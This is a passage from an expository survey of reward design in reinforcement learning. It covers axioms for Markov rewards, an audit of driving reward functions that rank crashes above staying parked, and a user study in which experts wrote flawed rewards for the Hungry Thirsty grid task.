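Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that makes such a replacement possible, and call it temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The difference in utility between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(step) between 0 and 1 that depends on the step and not on the two futures. Together with the four classical axioms, this condition holds exactly when the utility has the form

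u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(future)

This is a discounted return whose discount factor may vary from step to step, as in White's method for ending a run.

The strict fork task satisfies the condition. Without a scuff, a future with a clean delivery is worth 1 more than one with no delivery. After a scuff, both are worth 0, so γ(scuff) must be 0. An ordinary step changes nothing, so its γ is 1. Delivery earns 1 and has a γ of 0, since later events no longer matter. These values depend on scuffs and deliveries, not on distances or slip probabilities, so they give the right ranking in every house. A constant discount factor cannot express the task this way, because it would have to be 0 for a scuff and 1 for an ordinary step. This explains why ending the run at the first bad state carried over well when no fixed penalty did.

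The owner who values a scuffed delivery at 0.6 can set γ(scuff) to 0.6, much as Chane-Sane and colleagues let a violation remove part of the future reward. But two scuffs reduce the delivery's value to 0.36. If she thinks the second scuff does no further harm, no fixed γ(scuff) works, and the robot needs to remember whether a scuff has already occurred.

The owner's preference for consistency at the pillars fails the condition altogether. Under the condition, adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it. Yet the owner prefers left at the second pillar after passing the first on the left, and right after passing it on the right. Bowling and colleagues use this argument against Abel and colleagues' version of the example. Abel and colleagues also give a simpler case, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling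 and colleagues reply that two policies with identical histories serve a goal equally well, so a preference between them is not about the goal.

David Abel and Will Dabney worked on both papers. The theorems do not conflict, because one is about which preferences over policies a Markov reward can express in a known environment, and the other is about which preferences over histories it can express in any environment.

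Most algorithms use a single constant discount factor, γ. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a goal must then satisfy a stricter axiom, in which every event shrinks the difference between futures by the same factor. If the discount factor need not be constant, they require only "memorylessness", which means that past events either leave preferences about the future unchanged or make the future irrelevant. Designers who fix γ for convenience therefore narrow the range of tasks they can express, even before they choose any rewards.

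Other researchers change the state instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as adding just enough memory to make a history-based reward Markov. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from axioms for preferences that may depend on the full history and derives a step-by-step formula for them. This formula is intended as a basis for replacing the history with a smaller state.

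Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. But two reward functions that rank policies the same way in one environment may rank them differently in another. Wall penalties of 0.3 and 0.6 ranked the robot's options identically before the furniture moved and differently afterwards. Similarly, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited human feedback in one environment may not identify a reward that works in another.

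### Goals that break the axioms

A strict priority breaks continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues give an axiom called "Safety First", under which any increase in the chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs any gain elsewhere. Suppose one route never marks a wall but delivers the fork only half the time, while another always delivers it but scuffs a wall once in 10,000 runs. Under a strict priority, the robot should take the first route. If a delivery earns 1, with no discounting, the penalty for a scuff must be above 5,000 to make the robot choose that route. In a house where the second route scuffs a wall once in a million runs, the penalty must be above 500,000. The required penalty grows without limit as scuffs become rarer, so although some finite penalty works in any given house, none works in every possible house.

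This example supports Littman and colleagues better than the two-room one does, because its task is defined by a result and stays the same from house to house. But it applies only to someone who would leave half the forks undelivered to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of a scuff. Most owners would accept some trade-off, in which case continuity may hold. Refusing any trade-off is more plausible when the risk is an injury than when it is scuffed paint.

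For strict goals, Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single reward with a list of rewards in order of priority. The learner compares policies on safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would justify a loss of safety. They prove that optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a designer can capture any set of deterministic policies by using several rewards, although Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressiveness comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

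Limits on expected costs violate independence, and they can make the right behavior depend on the environment. Suppose the owner allows scuffs on at most 10% of days and otherwise wants as many deliveries as possible. A careful route delivers 80% of the time without scuffs, and a fast one always delivers but always scuffs the wall. If there is a fork to carry every day, the robot must take the careful route. If the dishwasher is empty on nine days out of ten, the fast route scuffs the wall on only 10% of days and delivers on 10% instead of 8%, so the robot should take it whenever there is a fork. The right route therefore depends on how often the owner runs the dishwasher. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal with abstract payoffs.

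Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions for when a single Markov reward can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and what they call modal tasks. They find that it cannot express most tasks of any of these kinds. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as a robot always being able to return to its charging dock. They are also a problem for utilities over histories. A robot can have the same history in two houses but be able to return to the dock in only one of them, and a utility that depends only on the history must assign both cases the same value.

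Completeness may be the hardest axiom for a designer to satisfy in practice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some goals are incomparable or have no common measure. If an owner can't say whether she would rather have a scuffed wall or a fork on the floor, she has no utility function over those histories, whether the environment is her own kitchen or another one.

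## Driving rewards that add up quantities in different units

The reward function for a self-driving car adds outcomes such as a late arrival, a rough ride, a speeding fine and an injured cyclist into one number, so its designer has to decide how they compare. Littman and colleagues begin with the difficulty that these outcomes have no common unit. To see how designers handle this in practice, Knox and colleagues audited 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine from the researchers themselves.

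Most of the rewards add up quantities in different units. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues published one in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecks the car completely. A total wreck therefore reduces the reward by the same amount as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

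Many of the terms don't measure outcomes. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward includes shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight use shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward.

### A crash halfway, or a parked car

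The simplest test in the audit compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

On a 1 km route, the CARLA reward gives the drive that ends in a crash a total of 501 (500 for progress plus 3 for speed, minus 2 for leaving the lane) and the parked car 0. Of the ten reward functions, one belongs to a task in which crashes appear to be impossible. Seven of the other nine give the crash a higher return than the parked car. If we exclude the one from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards, the count is six of eight.

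The usual cause is that the car receives a reward at every time step, and a step often lasts only a tenth of a second. In one of the seven, a step at the desired speed adds 1 to the total reward and a crash subtracts 1, so a crash cancels out a tenth of a second of good driving.

Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds to calculate these totals. They also summed the rewards without discounting, which they consider correct for a task that ends, although nearly all of the papers used a discount factor in training. They expect the overall result to hold under other assumptions, which is easy to believe given the margin of 501 to 0.

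Under the CARLA reward, a safe arrival earns 1,003, twice as much as the crash, because a crash ends the run and the car loses the rest of its progress. A trained car that can arrive safely will therefore do so, despite the wrong ordering. The ordering matters when the car can't reliably arrive and should stay parked, for instance in thick fog or on streets unlike those it trained on.

### How much risk makes driving worthwhile

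A reward function can correctly rank a safe arrival above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, yet still make reckless driving worthwhile. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example with rewards of 10 for a safe arrival, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

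The audit therefore also looks for the indifference point, the chance of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

The owner of the fork robot answered the same kind of question about scuffed deliveries, but here the reward function already implies an answer, and the test is a way to calculate it. In the example from the slides, p is 50/60, or five arrivals for every crash.

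To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. For each crash there are p/(1 − p) complete trips, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, so driving breaks even with parking at

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Only two of the nine reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, and so only two have an indifference point. One, by Isele and colleagues, is for turning at an intersection, a route of about 20 metres. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Driving breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km. The other belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, which has a crash penalty that grows with the square of the speed. It breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for this crash, but the 1.02 km matches the value that its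 formula actually gives, about −2,342.)

The human baseline is the estimated rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to allow for drunkenness. All nine reward functions rank driving above parking even at this crash rate. The most cautious, LeTS-Drive's, ranks the two equally at about 2,000 times the baseline rate.

The comparison is rough, because the LeTS-Drive figure assumes a crash at walking pace, and many collisions at that speed would never be reported to the police. If the crash happens at 36 km/h instead, the same method gives about one crash every 45 km (this calculation is not in the audit). The figure for the drunk teenager is about 2,000 km, so the conclusion still holds.

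The intersection reward also shows that the indifference point can move while the crash penalty stays the same. Isele and colleagues stop a run after 20 seconds when the car has a clear view and after 60 seconds when something blocks it. With the longer limit, a parked car loses 3 instead of 1. If a successful turn takes as long as before, driving then scores the same as staying parked at one crash every 0.05 km. So the reward makes more than twice as many crashes acceptable at the intersections where the car can see less.

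### The same numbers in another town

Route length can have the same effect. Neither of the two calculations below is in the audit.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each kilometre driven, −C for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A car that averages D km per crash earns an average of D − C per crash, so driving breaks even with staying parked when D = C, regardless of how long the routes are.

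Now suppose she gives a fixed bonus B on arrival and nothing for distance. Driving breaks even when pB = (1 − p)C, which means C/B arrivals for every crash. On routes of length L, the conversion formula then gives

km per crash = (C/B + 0.5) × L

| Reward | Break-even on 1 km routes | Break-even on 10 km routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per km, −100 for a crash | 100 km per crash | 100 km per crash |
| 1 on arrival, −100 for a crash | 100.5 km per crash | 1,005 km per crash |

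With the arrival bonus, the same two numbers therefore require ten times the distance between crashes in a town where trips are ten times as long. A designer who tuned them on long suburban routes and then moved the car to a compact city centre would lower its safety standard without changing the reward.

The bonus breaks even at 100 arrivals per crash everywhere, so it carries over well for someone who counts crashes per trip. For that person, the break-even point of the reward per kilometre changes from town to town, from 100 trips per crash on the short routes to ten on the long ones. Regulators, however, tend to count by distance. California, for instance, requires companies to report the miles driven per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over.

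Even the reward per kilometre can fail the ordering test on a long enough route. With C = 100, a crash halfway along a 300 km trip earns 150 − 100 = 50, which is more than parking earns.

### Why the terms resist addition

Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should account for progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They tried to write three of these as terms of a reward function and had difficulty with each.

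If a reward measures progress by the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and declines the others. Most commuters would much rather have the second car. The value of half a trip also depends on the passenger's purpose, such as whether they are going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours with the police and the courts, or time in prison. It also uses police and court resources, and a designer who includes these has to make sure that the collision penalty doesn't already cover part of them. Laws also vary by region. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers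 left out any penalty for driving through without stopping. In CARLA, where stopping is compulsory, the cars often failed to stop. In 62% of the 117 violations that the researchers watched, the car had no other traffic to deal with, so driving through was consistent with the Tartu rule.

Comfort is hard even to measure. A car that brakes late can frighten a passenger, although it was in control the whole time. Passengers may not want to fill in a survey after every ride, and people report their own experience unreliably. Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether passengers use the service again.

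If a designer penalises both collisions and repair bills, the two terms overlap, so damage to the car counts twice while harm to a cyclist counts once. To correct this, the designer would have to split the collision penalty into injuries, damage to other people's property and repairs, and then count repairs in only one of the two terms.

Adding may also be the wrong operation. If success means arriving *and* not hitting anything, a sum is a poor fit because enough progress can make up for a collision, as it did in seven of the nine rewards. The slip example had the same problem.

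### Pricing everything in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in a currency. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, with outcomes that have no market price valued at what people are willing to pay to get or avoid them. Reinforcement learning for stock trading and tax collection already measures reward in money, but they knew of no driving system trained this way.

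Surprisingly many outcomes already have a price, including the risk of death. US government agencies use a "value of statistical life", which the Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. It prices small changes in risk, not the life of a known person. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

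Suppose a faster route saves five minutes but adds one in ten million to the chance that somebody dies. If a death is priced at $11.6 million, the extra risk costs $1.16, so the faster route is better if the passenger's time is worth more than about $14 an hour. On another road the minutes and the risk will be different, but the prices of time and death stay the same, so the designer doesn't need to retune them. Littman and colleagues want task specifications to carry over between environments in this way. People can also inspect these prices more easily than a crash penalty of 10 that a designer chose by watching a simulator.

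A reward based on willingness to pay has to specify whose willingness counts. A passenger who values her time at $20 an hour wants the faster route, while one who values his at $10 wants the slower. A cyclist along the way bears some of the risk but saves no time. People with less money can't pay as much for the same safety, so if prices followed each neighbourhood's willingness to pay, cars would take more risks in poorer neighbourhoods. A single national figure avoids this, but it no longer reflects what the people at risk would pay.

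Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the people with a stake in a car's driving range from passengers and manufacturers to regulators and local residents, and that the weight each group deserves may differ between vehicles and regions. They conclude that an ideal solution might need many reward functions, or a single one that takes the local context as an input. A function that looks up local weights in a table could stay the same from town to town, but someone would still have to choose the weights for each town.

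Converting the quantities to money doesn't work for someone who gives safety strict priority, because if a death has any finite price, enough saved minutes will outweigh some risk of death.

### Large penalties and cars that won't move

A crash penalty that matched human standards would be far larger than those in the audit, and it could prevent the car from learning to drive. The car crashes constantly at the start of training, so with a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that staying still is better than driving at its current skill level, and never get the practice it needs.

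*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) keeps its crash penalty small for this reason. *DriveMind* (2025) describes similar trouble with two earlier rewards. One penalised only collisions, so the best strategy was often to stay still. The other produced comfortable but often overly conservative driving, because large safety penalties dominated.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the task with the method of learning it. A crash is equally bad throughout training, but the penalty that best discourages crashes without stopping the car changes with how well the car currently drives. They recommend setting the true penalty by real-world standards, starting training with a small fraction of it, and raising the penalty to its full value as the car improves. Temporarily reducing the penalty is a form of shaping, and once the full penalty applies, the optimal policy is the one that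 the true reward defines. The designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

This schedule is only a proposal for driving, with experiments left to future work. Chane-Sane and colleagues used a similar schedule for many of their walking robot's constraints, and the robot learned to walk.

A small crash penalty doesn't guarantee movement either. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier driving system whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. With larger training batches, the car stayed still on many routes because it already received a lot of reward for its position and heading. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. At the normal batch size, Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it received the full speed reward for standing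 still at red lights, which last a long time in CARLA.

Software can also shrink a very large penalty by clipping rewards to a fixed range. Knox warns about algorithms that do this, and gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the range is −1 to 1, the learner receives a penalty of only 1 for a collision. On 1 km routes, the formula for a fixed bonus then gives a break-even point of one crash every 1.5 km instead of one every million km.

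### Leaving the weights open

Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets the designer postpone choosing weights. The learner keeps the reward terms separate and learns a set of policies to choose from later. Some methods store the expected total of each term for every policy, such as its fuel use and travel time. When the price of petrol changes, the software multiplies the stored totals by the new prices and picks the policy with the best sum, with no further training. Knox and colleagues think this could suit driving, where some prices change often.

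This method works better when the prices change than when the roads change, because the stored totals describe what each policy does in the environment where the car trained. In another town, the same policy may use more fuel and crash more often.

A related technique has become common in self-play, where one policy drives every car in a simulation. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use a weighted sum of terms such as collisions and comfort, but draw new weights at random for each car in each run and give them to the policy as input. A single policy learns to drive cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes the same method in Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the passenger choose between a fast mode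 and a comfort mode. The comfort mode gives less reward for speed and subtracts the square of the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. The crash penalty is much the same in both modes.

That division seems sensible. Passengers can judge how much smoothness they would give up to arrive earlier, but they shouldn't set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

Somebody still has to choose the weights before the car drives, and Knox and colleagues point out that most of their tests apply to that choice. Leaving the weights open also doesn't help if the right value lies outside the range used in training. Sisask and colleagues draw the collision weight from between 0 and 1, and even at 1 the penalty is far too small to pass the audit's tests.

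### Driving rewards since the audit

The figures below apply the audit's two tests to that reward and two others from 2025. Jaeger and colleagues give 100 points for completing a route and subtract 1 for a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 on arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. With their largest weight, a crash at 50 km/h subtracts 2.4. The papers do not include these calculations, which count only the rewards just listed.

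| Reward | Crash halfway, compared with parking | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | higher (49 against 0) | none: even certain crashes beat parking |
| Sisask and colleagues, at 50 km/h | higher on routes over 1.3 km | one crash per 0.7 km |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 1 km routes | lower | one vehicle hit per 0.9 km, or one pedestrian or cyclist per 1.1 km |

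None of them comes near the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 km. The arrival bonus of 25 also makes the result depend on route length again, so on 10 km routes the last row becomes 9 km and 11 km. That reward also has terms for speed and progress, which make driving even more attractive and could reverse the ordering. For Sisask and colleagues, the break-even point also depends on the speed limit. On a 30 km/h street, the waypoints are closer together and the crash penalty is smaller, so driving breaks even at one crash per 0.3 km.

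Yet some of these cars drive fairly well. On a CARLA benchmark, the car trained by Jaeger and colleagues had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. It trained on 30 times as much data, and with equal data its reward led by only 4 points in driving score, but the car clearly did not learn to crash. Gigaflow, whose reward Sisask and colleagues largely copied, reportedly covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In both the newer systems, a crash can end the run, so that the car loses all its later reward, and this seems to provide much of the deterrent that the penalty doesn't. The audit's tests show that a reward function states the task badly, but not that a car trained on it will drive badly in the environment where it was trained.

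Some designers have moved away from plain sums. Jaeger and colleagues multiply progress by factors between 0 and 1 for speeding, leaving the lane or giving an uncomfortable ride. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does something similar but also subtracts penalties for near-collisions and for straying towards the edge of the road. The factors have no units, so designers don't have to convert discomfort into metres. But they still have to choose how much each factor reduces the reward, and a factor of 0.5 for discomfort makes two uncomfortable kilometres worth one comfortable one. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses a sum, adding terms for distance, relative speed and distance from the lane centre, and a fixed amount for finishing or crashing.

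### Where the weights come from

Eight of the author teams in the audit told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. A designer who judges a reward by the driving it produces may never calculate the trade-offs its weights imply, which explains how odd weightings, such as a penalty of 0.00002 for a wreck, go unnoticed.

Knox and colleagues suspect that weights found this way fit the conditions of the tests too closely, including the learning algorithm and the length of training. Jaeger and colleagues found an example when they moved their system from CARLA to nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. Every nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier, and a car that had finished could crash without losing any reward. It drove aggressively until they added a bonus for surviving each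 step. They then tried a weighted sum that copied nuPlan's scoring formula. Together with twice as much training data, it raised the score by about 2.5 points, but in preliminary tests the same kind of sum made driving in CARLA worse. Cars in CARLA could collect the rewards for comfort and safe distances by standing still, whereas cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so they can't avoid driving.

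*Driving is a Game* (2025) found the opposite for a planner with a collision cost of 1.5, a progress weight of 0.9 and a comfort weight of 0.15. On one benchmark, changing the weights had little effect on the planner's results, but removing a term did affect them. On a second benchmark with more interaction between cars, removing the collision terms hurt results more. Exact weights may therefore matter less than the retuning argument suggests, at least within one benchmark, but how much a term matters can still change with the traffic. Booth and colleagues tested the suspicion about trial and error more directly in a controlled experiment on a much simpler task.

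## Experts designing a reward for a small grid world

Booth and colleagues ran their experiment on a task where only one outcome counts, so the reward doesn't have to balance competing outcomes as a driving reward does. The outcome is easy to measure, and the designer sets just four numbers. Yet 16 of the 30 people they asked to write a reward for it, all with training in reinforcement learning, submitted one that fails when two objects on the map are far apart.

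### The Hungry Thirsty task

Hungry Thirsty takes place on a small square grid, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some of the moves. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

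The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks, and walks back, so even the best one spends much of its time walking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that in one layout with food and water in neighbouring corners, an optimal agent is not hungry on about 96 of the 200 steps.

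The reward in this experiment can depend only on hunger and thirst, so a designer writes it as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

- a for each step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty
- b for hungry but not thirsty
- c for thirsty but not hungry
- d for neither.

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task metric exactly, giving 1 for every step without hunger, wherever the food and water are. Any reward of the form [x, x, y, y] with y above x is equivalent, because every run has 200 steps and the change only shifts and rescales the total reward. So this task has an environment-independent reward, unlike the slip example with its single penalty, and a designer can derive it directly from the task description.

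### Valid nearby, invalid far away

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They worked in a programming notebook, talked aloud while an experimenter took notes, and had to train at least three agents. They earned $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

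Booth and colleagues asked the experts for a reward that works for all 12 placements of the food and water. The walking distance ranges from 3 to 9 steps on the small grid and from 5 to 16 on the large one. To test a reward, they calculated its optimal policy directly from the known dynamics and checked whether that policy scored as well on the task metric as the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. This test involves no trial-and-error learning, so a reward that fails it specifies the wrong task.

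In the easier placements, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) were. At least 11 participants therefore wrote a reward that was valid in some of these layouts but not others.

One expert, P23 in the paper, submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. When the food is far away, the optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why.

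An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. Suppose it goes to the food instead, n steps away. On the way out it is hungry but not thirsty and still earns 0.5 per step. At the food it earns 1.0 per step until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average. On the way back it is hungry and thirsty and loses 0.05 per step. The average reward per step of the round trip is

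(0.5n + 10 − 0.05n)/(n + 10 + n) = (10 + 0.45n)/(10 + 2n)

This is 0.71 when the food is three steps away and falls to 0.50 at about nine steps, where the trip stops being worthwhile.

The estimate overstates the value of the trip, because the agent may get thirsty before it reaches the food and have to turn back. Its chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9ⁿ, or 73% at three steps and 39% at nine. Allowing for this reduces the break-even distance to five or six steps, depending on when within a step thirst sets in. At nine steps the agent then earns about 0.4 per step by travelling and 0.5 by staying, so it stays. Even for food three steps away, the simple estimate predicts 125 steps without hunger out of 200, well above the 96 that Muslimani and colleagues found in their easy layout.

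For any four numbers, the simple estimate makes the trip worthwhile when

n(b − a) < 10(d − b)

The difference b − a is the extra reward a hungry agent gets when it is not thirsty. If it is zero, as in the task metric, and d is above b, the trip is worthwhile at any distance. If it is positive, the agent should stay at the water when the trip is longer than some threshold. The table applies this to rewards from the study and to one that earlier researchers found worked best in a version of the task without a time limit.

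| Reward [a, b, c, d] | Where it comes from | Trip stops being worthwhile at |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | the task metric | no distance |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | earlier research | about 128 steps |
| [−5, 15, 5, 100] | submitted by participant P20 | about 43 steps |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | submitted by participant P23 | about 9 steps |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | written by participant P25 | about 5 steps |

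This comparison shows that P23's 0.5 has the same flaw as the fork robot's penalty of 0.3 for a scuff. Each number works only up to a certain distance, which its designer never chose. A reward that passes the comparison could still be invalid, because the comparison covers only two policies.

The results on the two grids fit this explanation. Ten of the 18 rewards written for the small grid were valid at the greatest distance, compared with four of the 12 written for the large grid, where the greatest distance is 16 steps. These groups are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

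The experiment also made the fault hard to notice. The notebook moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent. In a third of the placements, they were in opposite corners, so someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout. A participant who did see one, and watched the agent fail, could not easily tell whether the new reward or the new layout had caused the failure.

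Booth and colleagues take these failures as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

### Rating each state by itself

Few participants used [0, 0, 1, 1], although it was available. All but one (97%) added some shaping, usually by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty or by penalising hunger. They didn't need to, because every algorithm on offer could learn from the task metric alone.

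In the recordings, most of the experts (83%) scored each of the four states by how good it was to be in. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both, and judged being only hungry better than being only thirsty. These scores rank the states reasonably, but used as a reward they lead the agent to drink forever, because the learner maximises total reward over the whole run and collects 0.3 at every step for being only hungry.

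Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards. They cite earlier work in which non-experts also neglected accumulation when they trained an agent by giving it feedback.

P23 did see the problem during the session, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward P23 submitted gives 0.5 for that state. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the last agent P23 trained had its food nearby and did well.

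Most of the participants worked by trial and error. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people kept to a single one. Half of them named a specific fault at least once before changing a number, but others changed numbers without giving a reason. The survey of practitioners found that trial and error is also the norm outside the laboratory. Of the 24 people surveyed, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year, 18 had judged their rewards by watching the agent after training, and only two had scored example runs.

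The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Littman and colleagues make about units. Hungry Thirsty has a single unit, steps without hunger, and a reward measured in that unit works in every layout. The participants themselves added a second quantity as a learning aid and had to decide how much reward to give it. Their answers depended on the layout, just as an invented penalty for scuffed paint would.

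### A reward that suits one learner and not another

A reward can also state the task correctly and still fail because a particular learner can't learn from it. A better algorithm might help in that case, for example when an agent stays at the water because it hasn't yet discovered the food. It won't help if the agent stays there because staying earns more reward.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it does better than some alternative in the learning contexts where the designer tried it, but worse than that alternative across the wider range of contexts. A learning context is the algorithm, its settings and the environment, so P23's reward could count as overfitted to a layout. However, Booth and colleagues' computational experiments vary only the algorithm and its settings.

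In the first set of experiments, they gave a, b, c and d values between −1 and 1, then removed rewards that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. For each reward, they trained ten agents by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training, then repeated the process with a different discount factor or learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the table).

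They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The values were 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12 between pairs of discount factors, and 0.11 between the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, so knowing which of two rewards is better at one setting barely helps predict which is better at another.

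Some of that disagreement must be noise. With ten agents per reward, two rewards from which agents learn almost nothing will be ranked in a random order, and the set includes many rewards that don't specify the task correctly. The correlation between two repeats at the same setting would show how much is noise. The discount factor also complicates the comparison because, unlike the learning rate, it can change which policy is optimal and not just how fast the learner finds it.

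The largest individual differences are more convincing because the researchers repeated the experiments behind them many more times. The table shows their totals converted to the average number of steps without hunger per 200-step run, counted over the whole of training.

| Reward | Learner | Steps without hunger per run |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | Q-learning, γ = 0.8 | 47 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | 6 |
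| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] | DDQN | 28 |
| [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] | A2C | 3 |

DDQN is a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, while A2C uses a network to adjust the policy directly. According to the simple estimate, the trip to the food is worthwhile at every distance on the grid for both rewards, so the problem seems to lie in the learning. The gap between DDQN and A2C was even wider in the first ten runs, at 46 steps versus almost none. It narrowed in the 30 repeats, as expected, since the researchers had picked the pair for being extreme.

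The comparison of DDQN and A2C comes from a second set of experiments, which used 107 rewards that participants had written at some point in their sessions. All 107 were valid in the easy layouts. The researchers trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO, a widely used relative of A2C. The rankings for PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25. The other five pairs of algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

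Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found a similar dependence outside the grid world. They trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft, varying one reward weight and one algorithm setting at a time over 100 values each. The best weight depended on the setting more strongly for some pairs than for others. They conclude that an automated search should tune reward weights and algorithm settings together.

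### Were the participants' rewards overfitted?

Booth and colleagues tested whether people overfit rewards in practice by looking at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each person had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one algorithm.

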